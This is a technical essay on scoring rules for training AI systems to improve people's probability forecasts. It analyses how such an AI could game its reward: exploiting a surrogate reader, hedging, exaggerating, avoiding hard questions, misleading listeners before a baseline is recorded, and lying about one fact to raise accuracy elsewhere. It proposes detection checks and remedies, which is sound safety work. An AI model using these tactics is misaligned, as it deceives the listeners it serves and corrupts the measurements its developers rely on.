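Training on single outcomes can still work with enough different questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B entirely on actual outcomes and improved its Brier score. All five scoring rules that Turtel and colleagues compared also improved the score. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites a 14-billion-parameter model trained on proper scores that matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. Football may be unusually hard because a game has well over a hundred plays but only one winner. If the model forecasts after every play, the same luck affects every reward from that game. A developer who trains on thousands of conversations about one election would have the same problem.

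The developer also has to decide how to score a missing forecast. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes two options for when a model fails to state a probability: the worst possible Brier score of 1, or 0.25, as if the model had said 50%. The milder penalty kept training from collapsing. With human listeners, though, it would give the AI a reason to drive some of them away. A stubborn listener who stays at 90% on an even chance has an expected score of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 the AI would get if she left without answering.

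### Exploiting the surrogate reader

A surrogate reader makes mistakes, and training reinforces text that scores higher because of them. Suppose the AI writes eight paragraphs that would help people equally, and the surrogate misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest-scoring paragraph will look about 0.28 better than average without being any better. If the surrogate's errors follow a pattern, such as overrating text with many percentages, the AI will learn to write that kind of text over thousands of training steps.

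A particular risk is that the surrogate can already answer the question. Suppose a paragraph names two books and leaves a person at 50% for each, but the surrogate recognises the right one and assigns it 80%. The model then scores −0.22 instead of −0.69, which weakens its incentive to tell people which book is more likely. LACIE's listener was also influenced by knowledge it was supposed to ignore. LACIE solved this by deleting the answer from the text, but a surrogate that has to assign probabilities to particular answers needs to see them.

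The persuasion experiment shows what happens when training puts too much weight on a stand-in for the goal. When Liu and colleagues gave the belief changes full weight instead of half, the best version of the model moved the listener's answers to the three questions just as far, to an average of 0.67, but won full acceptance only 30.0% of the time, compared with 52.5%. It had learned to draw receptive answers from the listener without getting it to agree. The listener was the real target, so the questions were a poor predictor of acceptance even for the model that answered them. When a simulated listener stands in for a person, there is also a gap between the simulation and the person, as with the simulated listeners that gave in to a script repeating one claim.

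A surrogate can be useful without being very accurate. Shu and colleagues' surrogate picked the more helpful of two sets of hints only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but training on it still improved real people's decisions. To make it harder to exploit, they averaged the predictions of five small networks, whose individual errors partly cancel. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all five share, and shared errors are likely because the networks learned from the same decisions and used the same underlying model to read the text.

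As a further precaution, Band and colleagues picked the five versions of their model that scored best with the surrogate, had Claude read new paragraphs from each, and kept the version with the lowest calibration error. This check can catch mistakes that the surrogate makes and Claude doesn't. But the surrogate was trained on Claude's readings, and the check would miss any misreading they share.

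Only tests with people can reveal those shared errors. In Band's tests, accuracy with human readers was 4.6 points lower than with Claude for the fully trained model, and 3.5 points lower for the version before reinforcement learning. The difference between these gaps is well within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign that the model had learned to exploit its surrogate. The model mostly stated plain percentages, which are hard to misread. A surrogate would have many more ways to misjudge how people respond to a model that argues with them, so the developer of such a model should have people read samples throughout training. If the surrogate's scores keep rising while people's scores stop improving, the developer should stop and retrain the surrogate on people's forecasts from the newest text.

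## Detecting hedging and the choice of easy questions

Testing with real people exposes a surrogate reader's mistakes, but an AI can still raise its score without making anyone better informed. It may keep its listeners cautious or talk to them about easier questions.

A plain Brier score discourages excessive caution. If the true chance of a rate cut is 80% and the AI leaves the listener at 50%, her expected score is worse by 0.3², or 0.09, than if it had brought her to 80%. The AI therefore has no reason to *hedge*, which here means steering listeners towards 50% when the evidence supports a more extreme probability. Meteorologists use the word more broadly. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* applies it whenever forecasters state a probability they don't believe, in either direction.

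Hedging starts to earn more reward than reporting true beliefs when the developer changes how the score becomes a reward. Slides from ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, quote two maxims from a 1967 paper by Murphy and Epstein. The first is that meteorologists should state their true beliefs. The second is that a meteorologist graded by a particular scoring system "can, and should, be expected to 'hedge'" for the best possible score. Training pushes an AI towards the second maxim because it reinforces whatever earns the reward.

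### Thresholds, caps and risk aversion

Suppose a developer wants to prevent serious errors and withholds the AI's reward whenever a listener's Brier score is above 0.3. A listener who gives an event an 80% probability scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so if 80% is the right probability, an honest AI loses its reward one time in five. A listener at 50% scores 0.25 either way, so the AI always keeps its reward, as it does for any probability from 45.3% to 54.7%. If the reward is fixed, the AI does best to leave every listener in that range, even when it is 99% sure of the answer.

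Other adjustments have different effects. The table shows where the AI would do best to leave the listener, depending on the true chance:

| How the developer rewards the AI | True chance 60% | True chance 80% | True chance 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Brier score | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Fixed reward if the Brier score is 0.3 or better | 45–55% | 45–55% | 45–55% |
| 1 minus the Brier score, but nothing if it is worse than 0.3 | 55% | 100% | 100% |
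| Brier score, with anything worse than 0.3 counted as 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Brier score, with anything better than 0.05 counted as 0.05 | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Average Brier score plus half its standard deviation (lower is better) | 50% | 60% | 84% |

In the third row, the same threshold produces hedging on uncertain questions and exaggeration on the others. At a true chance of 80%, the AI earns an average of 0.776 by leaving the listener just under 55%, 0.768 by being honest and 0.80 by making her certain. Once the AI would lose its whole reward if the event didn't happen, it earns the most by taking her to 100%. Capping the penalty has a similar effect, because the AI loses no more when a listener is wrong at 100% than when she is wrong at 60%. Capping the reward at a score the developer considers good enough removes any reason to take a listener beyond 78%.

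The last row represents a developer who wants consistent results and so penalizes variation. A listener at *f*, where *f* is at least 0.5, has two possible Brier scores, which differ by 2*f* − 1. Their standard deviation is (2*f* − 1)√(*p*(1 − *p*)). If the developer adds *k* times this to the average, the AI does best to leave the listener at

*f* = *p* − *k*√(*p*(1 − *p*))

or at 50% if the formula gives less than that. With *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.5, the result is 60%. A developer who judged the AI only by its worst conversation would push every listener to 50%.

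Applying the threshold to an average makes an honest AI less likely to fail by chance. Over ten independent questions about events that each have an 80% chance of happening, its average is above 0.3 only if at least five of the events don't happen, which has a probability of about 3%. But an AI that leaves everyone at 50% still never fails, so a developer who wants to exclude bad AIs should use the threshold once, on an average over hundreds of questions, and keep it out of the training reward.

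### Vague wording

An AI can also hedge by being vague. "A cut is possible" can't turn out to be false, whereas "there will probably be a cut" can look like a mistake. Under the listener score alone, vagueness doesn't raise the AI's score, because a listener who learns nothing keeps her original probability. But many developers also penalize false statements. Suppose the AI can bring a listener from 50% to 80% by stating a clear probability, which improves her expected Brier score by 0.09. If the developer deducts 0.5 whenever a confident prediction fails, the AI's expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, which is more than the gain. It would score better by saying that things could go either way. The developer can avoid this by checking only the AI's claims about the evidence for accuracy and using the scoring rule to judge its forecasts.

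Hedging looks like underconfidence in the data. For example, events that listeners call 60% likely might happen 80% of the time. With 100 such questions, the observed frequency has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is easy to see. A cluster of answers between 45% and 55% suggests a threshold. However, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) points out that the standard ways of measuring calibration and discrimination assume repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, so the developer should check whether the gap also appears within individual topics.

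Listeners may be underconfident because the AI hedged, or because they heard "80%" and moved only to 60%. To tell which, the developer can ask the AI for its own forecast in a separate session, without a listener, and compare the answer with what it told people. If it forecasts 80% there but tells listeners that the chances are about even, it is hedging.

### Contests reward extreme forecasts

When several forecasters compete for one prize, a forecaster can often improve her chance of winning by exaggerating. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever it happens, which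 she thinks has an 80% chance. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, describe a worse case, in which a forecaster who honestly says 50% can never win against rivals who say 10% and 90%.

People do exploit this. The winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. He explained his method in an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote.

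A developer runs a similar contest by training several versions of an AI and releasing the one with the best listener score. The winning version may have gamed the score without planning to. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that forecasters who happen to distort their probabilities in a way the contest rewards may rise to the top.

With only a few questions, an AI that makes its listeners overconfident can get the better score by luck. Suppose every event has an 80% chance, and one AI leaves its listeners at 80% while another moves them to 100%. The second AI's expected Brier score is 0.04 worse, but it still gets the better total 80% of the time with one question, 33% with five, 10% with 25 and about 0.2% with 100.

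With more competitors, an honest forecaster also has more lucky gamblers to beat. Sempere and Lawsen simulated 10,000 contests with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 forecasters. The forecasters most likely to reach the top five were skilled ones who took the question closest to 50% and randomly answered 0% or 100%. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly were the least likely to reach the top five, behind even the unskilled ones. In another simulation, with five questions about quantities, a forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting them honestly and 17.3% when distorting two of them.

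### The lottery remedy

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty the strictly best strategy in every case unless it picks the winner partly by chance. In their solution, each of *n* forecasters wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. These probabilities always add up to 1. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so under a proper rule honesty gives her the best chance of winning. The method needs a score with fixed limits, which excludes the log score.

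The drawback is that the better forecaster wins only slightly more often. For an event with an 80% chance, an honest AI that leaves its listener at 80% would win only 51.1% of the time against one that leaves its listener at 95%. For independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. In this example, the honest AI would need about 5,300 questions for a 95% chance of winning the prize, but only about 77 if the developer compared average Brier scores instead.

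Frongillo and colleagues analyse a method that needs fewer questions. It makes each forecaster's chance of winning grow exponentially with her total score, which keeps honest reporting approximately the best strategy. The method tolerates some correlation between questions, but if each event is closely tied to as many as *b* others, the number of questions needed for their guarantee grows with *b*². No method works when the correlation is strong. In their example, a single coin toss determines whether every event has a 25% chance or a 75% chance. If one rival says 25% for every event and another says 75%, one of them will look better than an honest forecaster who says 50%, however many events there are.

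The lottery's drawbacks seem to outweigh its benefits for choosing between AI versions. A developer can train each version on its own score, so that no version gains by beating the others, and then compare them on hundreds of varied questions. If the winner won by gambling, its listeners will be overconfident and its score will get worse on a fresh set of questions. Any winner's score is likely to decline somewhat, because luck helps decide who comes first, so the developer should retest the runners-up as well.

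### Skipping the hard questions

Even an honest forecaster can improve their average score by choosing which questions to forecast. Sempere and Lawsen state as a theorem that a forecaster who wants to lower an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question whose true probability is between *p* and 1 − *p*.

If an event has a chance *q* and the forecaster says *q*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If her current average is *p*(1 − *p*), answering a question with *q* between *p* and 1 − *p* worsens that average in expectation, even if she knows the chance exactly. To protect an average of 0.16, she should therefore skip every event with a chance between 20% and 80%. A forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen that average whether or not the event occurs, because it scores above 0.16 either way.

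Skipping questions lowers the average, which widens the range of questions to skip. Suppose the true chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and an AI always informs its listeners fully. If it repeatedly drops the questions that would worsen its latest average, this happens:

| Share of questions answered | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.167 |
| 42% | 0.091 |
| 20% | 0.047 |
| 10% | 0.024 |

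The AI's apparent error has fallen by 86%, although its knowledge is unchanged and it has stopped helping with nine out of ten questions.

An AI in conversation can avoid hard questions in more ways than a person in a tournament can, such as by declining to answer or changing the subject. A listener might ask whether the governing party will win next month's election, which has a 55% chance. The AI replies that elections are hard to predict and starts discussing whether turnout will be above 40%, which has a 97% chance. If the developer scores whichever question they end up discussing, the best expected Brier score improves from 0.2475 to 0.0291.

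The timing of answers can select questions too. "Will the prime minister leave office this year?" can resolve yes on any day, but it can resolve no only at the end of the year. If a developer trains on answers as they arrive, the AI will at first see only departures and learn to overestimate their probability. The developer can avoid this by waiting until the deadline of every question in a batch before scoring any of them. Sempere and Lawsen found a related fault on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, which averaged a forecaster's scores over the days until a question resolved. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise resolves no after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens but only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't, so the forecast with the best expected score in those weeks is 74%. The company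 told them that it already knew of the problem and that its professional forecasters use a platform with a proper rule.

### What an improvement score changes

An improvement score can reverse the AI's preference between questions. Question A has a true chance of 95%, and the listener says 90%. Question B has a true chance of 60%, and she says 30%. If the AI fully informs her, the expected results are:

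| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score before | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Brier score after | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| Improvement | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

An AI judged by average Brier score does best by talking about A, where it has almost nothing to add. Under the improvement score, it does best by talking about B, where the conversation produces 36 times as much improvement. The improvement score is a much better incentive for an AI that chooses its topics, but it also has problems.

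The AI now benefits from finding listeners who are badly misinformed. On question B, informing someone who starts at 5% earns 0.3025, while informing someone who starts at 55% earns 0.0025. This incentive is partly useful because it rewards helping the people who are most wrong. But an AI that cuts other conversations short to look for such people neglects everyone else, and its high score can't be compared with that of an AI whose listeners started out well informed.

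Some people who seem misinformed have only given a careless first answer. Suppose everyone in a group believes the correct 60%, but each time they are asked, they answer 40%, 60% or 80% with equal probability. Those who first say 40% or 80% have an average squared error of 0.04. When asked again, they average about 0.027, an improvement of 0.013 without any help. A control group corrects for this only if the developer also selects its members by their first answers. If the AI is seeking out people who seem misinformed, its listeners will give less accurate first answers than other people do on the same questions, and the difference will grow during training.

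### Misleading people before the baseline

An AI can also create the errors it later corrects. Suppose the true chance is 80% and a listener would say 70% on her own. An honest AI can earn 0.01 by bringing her to 80%. If the AI talks her down to 40% before the developer records her baseline credence, it earns 0.16 for bringing her to 80%.

She ends up well informed, but not every listener comes back for the correction. If a quarter of them stay at 40%, the average squared error is 0.25 × 0.16, or 0.04, compared with 0.01 if the AI had never spoken. Its average reward across everyone it misled is 0.12, twelve times what it would have received for being honest.

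Researchers know this strategy from prediction markets. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) describes Hanson's market scoring rule as "myopically" honest because it guarantees honesty only from traders who ignore their later profits. Whether deception is profitable for traders who do look ahead depends on how the traders' evidence is related. The University of Michigan's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* says that deceiving later traders is a real possibility under a wide range of conditions.

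Something similar may have happened on the betting site PredictIt in 2017, in a case that Sempere and Lawsen recount. An unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll in which the singer Kid Rock led Michigan's senator, Debbie Stabenow. The market's price for her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70 the same day. Michael McDonald, a political scientist who looked into it, thought that moving the market was one motive, though probably less important than trolling the press. If her true chance was 78%, an AI that took 63% as its baseline would have gained 0.0225 just by telling people to ignore the poll.

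To prevent this, the developer should record the baseline before the AI has any contact with the listener. Where an AI talks to the same people repeatedly, the developer should measure every change from the first baseline, including the harmful ones. In the example, the AI would then earn only the 0.01 it could have earned honestly. Chen and colleagues also propose discounting later payments, so that a forecaster who misleads first and corrects later ends up worse off. Discounting works only if the developer also scores the misleading step.

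A control group doesn't fully solve the problem if the AI is already in wide use, because its members may have read or heard what the AI says. Sempere and Lawsen describe the equivalent trick on forecasting sites, where a person fills fake accounts with bad forecasts to look better by comparison. To check for such manipulation, the developer can compare the first answers of people who have used the AI with those of similar people who haven't. If the earlier users are less accurate on exactly the questions where the AI is later credited with a large improvement, the AI has probably been misleading them.

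### Fixing the questions in advance

Most of these incentives disappear if the AI can't choose the questions. The developer, or someone else with no stake in the AI's score, draws the questions and assigns listeners at random. Every assigned conversation then counts, whatever the AI does in it. If the AI declines to discuss the question, the developer still asks the listener for her probability and scores her answer.

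According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench requires a model to answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and fills in 50% for any it misses. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, and an honest forecaster never expects to do worse than that, so she has no reason to skip a question. Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling the gaps with the crowd's median instead. If a listener leaves early and won't answer again, the natural replacement for the missing score is the control group's average score on that question, which gives the AI neither credit nor penalty. But an AI that expects a listener to score worse than the control group would still gain by driving that listener away, so the developer also has to track how many people leave.

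On a live service, the developer can't fix the questions in advance because people bring their own. The developer could add up the improvements instead of averaging them. Suppose an AI has averaged an improvement of 0.05 and meets a listener whose judgment it can improve by only 0.01. Talking to her lowers its average but raises its total, so an AI scored on its total has no reason to avoid her. But a total also rewards quantity. Ten improvements of 0.01 count for more than one of 0.09, and an AI might divide one question into ten near-duplicates to get credit ten times. When the developer fixes the number of questions and listeners, the total and the average create the same incentives.

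An AI can also raise its total by repeating other people's opinions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that when a site compares each forecaster with the average score of the others, repeating the crowd's average forecast is never worse than skipping the question, even for someone who knows nothing about it. The average forecast scores better than the forecasters do on average, because some of their errors cancel. Lawsen, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, estimated that copying the median there could take someone into the top 100 within months. The crowd's average may be new and useful to a listener, so an AI that repeats it deserves some credit, but it hasn't shown any judgment of its own.

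A developer can detect whether the AI is skipping hard questions by comparing the questions people asked with the ones it answered. For every question asked, the developer can record a probability from a market price or a separate model's forecast. If the AI answers 95% of the questions with probabilities below 20% or above 80%, but only half of those in between, it is choosing the easy ones.

### Percentages and skill scores

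A developer might want to express improvement as a percentage. Weather forecasters do this with a *skill score*, which is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the Brier score of a reference forecast. It is 0 for a forecaster who only matches the reference and 1 for a perfect one. Murphy warned in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973) that two common versions were improper. The version calculated for each forecast separately could encourage a lot of hedging, in the broad sense, while the version calculated over a whole collection encouraged much less and was close to proper with at least 100 forecasts.

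Dividing a listener's later score by her first score can reward the AI for leaving her with the wrong probability. If she starts at 70%, her first score is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the division makes any later error count more than five times as much when the event happens. If the true chance is 80%, the AI acts as if the odds were 0.8/0.09 to 0.2/0.49, or about 22 to 1, and does best to move her to 96%. If the true chance is 30%, the odds become 0.3/0.09 to 0.7/0.49, or 7 to 3, and the AI does best to leave her at 70%, which is 40 percentage points too high.

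GRPO's division by the standard deviation has the same flaw, because the divisor depends on the outcome. In a test on synthetic data, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a calibration error of 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. Accuracy was 75.1% in both cases.

According to Jolliffe and Stephenson, a skill score preserves the incentive to report honest probabilities if the reference score it divides by is a constant taken from other data. If the reference score comes from the same outcomes that the forecaster is trying to predict, the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample. The developer should therefore subtract the reference score during training and use percentage skill scores only to report results over hundreds of questions.

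The choice of reference also determines what counts as no skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over separate forecasts can give all uninformed forecasters the same expected result. If events happen 30% of the time, someone who always says 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and someone who always says 50% has 0.25. An AI that knows only the base rate would show an improvement of 0.04 over people who say 50%, and none over people who already know the base rate. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best uninformed forecast, which here is 30%.

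### Adjusting for difficulty

When two AIs have answered different questions, the developer can try to estimate how hard each question was and subtract that from the scores. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain how ForecastBench does this. For questions from prediction markets, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For questions generated from public data, a statistical model divides each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question, so a question on which everyone did badly counts as hard. In the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, which Dominus cites, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the plain Brier score.

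Subtracting the market's score leaves the forecaster's edge over the market, which is zero for anyone who copies the price. The models saw a price from ten days earlier, and Dominus tested whether 527 entries had improved on it. He found that 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests.

Adjustment doesn't make all questions equally attractive, though. Across 423,396 forecasts, the average entry did best relative to the market where the price was closest to 50%, and worst where the market was nearly certain. The difference was 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' advantage over the market. For the 90 strongest entries it was 0.013. An AI that can choose its topics could therefore raise its adjusted score by picking questions priced near 50%, which it would learn to avoid under a plain Brier score. In the comparison between superforecasters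 and AI systems, Dominus found that the different mix of questions changed the superforecasters' result by only 0.0006, but nobody in that comparison was choosing questions to exploit the adjustment.

The adjustment also depends on how well shared questions link the forecasters. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues had to compare them through other models that had answered some of each set. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that each such statistical layer adds uncertainty. A developer comparing two AI assistants can avoid much of this uncertainty by including the same few hundred randomly chosen questions in both trials. If one assistant leads on adjusted scores but not on the shared questions, its lead probably comes from the questions it chose or from errors in the adjustment.

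## Detecting exaggeration and influence on the outcome

Even when the developer fixes the questions and uses a proper score, the AI may lack an incentive to be honest. If a listener discounts what the AI says, the AI can make her judgment more accurate by exaggerating.

Suppose a listener gives a rate cut a 50% chance and moves halfway to whatever probability the AI states. The AI's own estimate is 70%. If it says 70%, she ends at 60%, and the expected Brier score is 0.22. If it says 90%, she ends at 70%, and the expected score is 0.21, the lowest (best) possible. The scoring rule rewards the AI for bringing her to its own estimate, as designed, but doesn't penalize it for exaggerating to get her there.

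If she starts at *a* and moves a fraction *w* of the way to the AI's statement, the best statement for an AI that believes *p* is

*s* = *a* + (*p* − *a*)/*w*

With *w* = 0.5, this is 2*p* − *a*, so the best statement depends on what the listener already thinks. An AI that believes 70% would say 90% to someone who starts at 50%, 70% to someone who starts at 70%, and 50% to someone who starts at 90%. If these three people compared forecasts, they would see that the AI had given each of them a different number. The AI also can't state a probability above 100%. For a listener who starts at 50%, its best statement is 100% whether it believes 76% or 99%, so she can't tell a likely event from a nearly certain one.

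Listeners who overreact give the AI the opposite incentive, to understate its confidence. The listener who counted the same evidence twice had correctly reached 75%, then moved to 90% when the AI agreed with her. The AI could have kept her at 75% by claiming to believe 50%.

### The overconfident-advice study

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested deliberate exaggeration on people. They used four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions: dating a painting, recognising a city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit posts and guessing someone's income level from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer on the same scale, and could then change their own. The "AI" answer was the average answer of people who had done the task earlier. It was right about 80% of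 the time, which participants knew, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

The researchers first collected answers from 49 to 79 people per task. After seeing the AI's advice, people changed their response only about half the time. The researchers used these data to train one small neural network to predict whether a person would react to the advice, and another to predict how far that person's response would move. They then searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would give the predicted final answers the best log score. This is a listener score with a surrogate listener, and it doesn't measure the accuracy of the AI's stated confidence. The resulting distortion never changed which answer the AI recommended, but it made the AI look fairly confident even in answers it barely favoured.

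In the main experiment, 50 new American participants per task received either the original or the exaggerated advice at random. The exaggerated version produced larger gains in accuracy and confidence on nearly all the tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues then repeated two of the tasks with British participants, again 50 per task:

| Task | Accuracy of the advice | Difference in people's final accuracy | Difference in confidence in the right answer |
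|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 90% | +8.5 points | +0.150 |
| Cities | 87% | +1.7 points | +0.140 |
| Both | 89% | +5.2 points | +0.149 |

Confidence here runs from −1 (certain of the wrong answer) to 1 (certain of the right one). The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant with both countries combined (p = 0.009).

But neither measure is a proper score. Accuracy records only which side of the midpoint a person chose. The confidence measure and the participants' bonus were linear, like Goldman's measure, so they rewarded extreme answers. The study is decent evidence that exaggeration helped people choose the right answer, but it doesn't show that their probabilities became more accurate.

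A further test with 100 people makes this distinction more important. Some participants saw every answer about the paintings at the same, nearly maximal confidence, so they couldn't tell from the display which answers were doubtful. Adjusted for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this crude display, 28.5 with the fitted exaggeration and 19.0 with the original advice. Each version had fewer than 30 participants, so the first two are effectively tied. Much of the benefit may have come simply from getting people to follow an adviser who knew more than they did.

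Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and they don't recommend the method for practical use. They also assumed that people would keep treating the advice the same way, although users may adapt to an AI over time.

### Replies and later tests

An experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, came out the other way. They asked 252 people to recognise American cities from photographs, with an AI that was always right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Half the participants got no help in judging the AI. The other half learned beforehand whether it was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and practised on ten photographs with feedback. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's advice added to people's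 accuracy:

| | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help in judging the AI | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Description of the AI and feedback | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed the exaggeration without help, and they adopted too many of its wrong answers. With help, 74% noticed, but they then rejected too many of its right answers.

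The two studies differ in how much more accurate the AI was than the people. In the painting task, people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice was right 90% of the time, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more would help. In Li and colleagues' task, people alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 70%, so participants had little to gain from following the AI more often and much more to gain from knowing when to follow it. This explanation fits the larger gains that Vodrahalli and colleagues saw on tasks with better advice, though nobody has tested it directly.

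In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried a milder correction, based on people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to "90%" as though it meant 80%, a system should display 90% when it predicts 80%. The researchers used a standard formula to correct for this bias in experiments on forecasts of rain (150 participants) and loan repayment (175 participants). Participants' decisions followed the corrected forecasts more closely than calibrated ones, but their stated trust in the system didn't change. Calibration alone made almost no difference to their decisions. The researchers didn't ask participants for probabilities, and decisions that follow a model more closely aren't necessarily more accurate.

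Exaggeration may also affect how confident people are in their own answers. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence drifts towards the confidence the AI expresses. This drift worsened the calibration of people who were already overconfident, but less so than the AI. Scoring a listener only on the question under discussion would miss any such harm to her judgment on other questions.

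### Listeners who learn to discount

People can learn to recognize when an AI is overconfident if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (*Learning to Trust*, 2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots and an AI's judgment of which colour had more. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could judge whether the AI was "correct" only by its stated confidence. They learned the answer after each of 50 rounds.

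With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. People with a well-calibrated AI ended at about the same accuracy, 86%. Learning was harder when the AI was right more often at low confidence than at high confidence, and 44% of people in that group never really learned the pattern.

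Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or not at all, as is usual with forecasts. Someone who asks an AI one question a month would need over four years to see 50 outcomes, and would have to remember what the AI had said each time.

If listeners do learn, further training may push the AI to exaggerate more. Suppose a listener who used to move halfway toward the AI's stated probability now moves only 40% of the way. To bring her from 50% to 70%, the AI has to say 100%. If she moves only a quarter of the way, even 100% takes her no further than 62.5%. Honest AIs also score worse, because a statement of 70% then leaves her at 55% instead of the 60% she reached when she moved halfway, and the expected penalty for her remaining error rises from 0.01 to 0.0225.

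If a developer scores each conversation separately, the AI has no incentive to protect its credibility. It would have one if people answered a series of short questions with feedback and the later conversations counted as heavily as the early ones. The feedback would also let people learn when to trust the AI. An AI that gains by exaggerating should lose its advantage as its listeners learn. An honest AI should do better over time, because a listener who comes to believe it fully will settle on 70% when it gives a probability of 70%.

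### Scoring what the AI says

The obvious remedy is to score the AI's stated probability along with the listener's. Leaving out the unavoidable part of each Brier score, the AI then wants to minimize

(*f* − *p*)² + *k*(*s* − *p*)²

where *f* is the listener's final credence, *s* is the AI's statement and *k* is the weight on that statement. For the listener who starts at 50% and moves halfway, with an AI that believes 70%, the best statements are:

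| Weight on the AI's statement | AI says | Listener ends at | Expected penalty for her error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% | 0 |
| 1 | 74% | 62% | 0.0064 |
| 3 | 71.5% | 60.8% | 0.0085 |
| 10 | 70.5% | 60.2% | 0.0095 |
| Honesty required | 70% | 60% | 0.01 |

Equal weights remove four fifths of the exaggeration, but no finite weight on the AI's own score removes all of it. If an exactly honest AI starts to exaggerate slightly, its own score barely worsens, because the Brier penalty is flat near its minimum, while the listener's score improves noticeably.

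The table also shows that the listener ends up further from the truth when the AI is honest than when it exaggerates. An AI can avoid most of this error by giving her better reasons to believe it. If its evidence persuades her to move 90% of the way to its stated probability, an honest 70% leaves her at 68%, and the penalty is only 0.0004. With equal weights, its best statement is then 71%, so it has hardly any reason to exaggerate.

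An AI can also raise her trust in worse ways. It might list only the evidence for a cut, then say "70%" emphatically, and raise her probability to 80%. Scoring the stated number doesn't penalize this exaggeration. A developer can look for it by deleting the number from the transcript and asking new readers with no opinion on the question what probability the text suggests. If they say 90%, the AI is exaggerating, even though 70% is its honest estimate.

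### Buying many truths with one falsehood

Rewarding an AI for a listener's total accuracy can encourage it to lie about one subject if the lie makes her more accurate on others. Suppose she distrusts official statistics and gives 50% to each of ten economic events that actually have an 80% chance. The AI invents a story that the head of the statistics office resigned rather than alter a figure. She now trusts the data and moves to 80% on all ten events, which improves her total expected Brier score by 10 × 0.09, or 0.90. Her credence in the false story also rises from 10% to 90%. If the developer scores that belief too, her score worsens by 0.80, and the AI still gains 0.10 by lying. If nobody scores it, the AI gains the full 0.90.

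Philosophers have made the same objection to theories that rate beliefs by how well they promote truth. Berker (2013) argues in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* that such theories permit implausible trade-offs, much as some moral theories permit sacrificing one person for the benefit of others. Berker takes Goldman as a leading example because Goldman counts a belief as justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The listener score takes its aim from Goldman, so it has the same problem. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* presents the problem as the question of what to do if forming one belief without evidence would enable someone to acquire many true ones.

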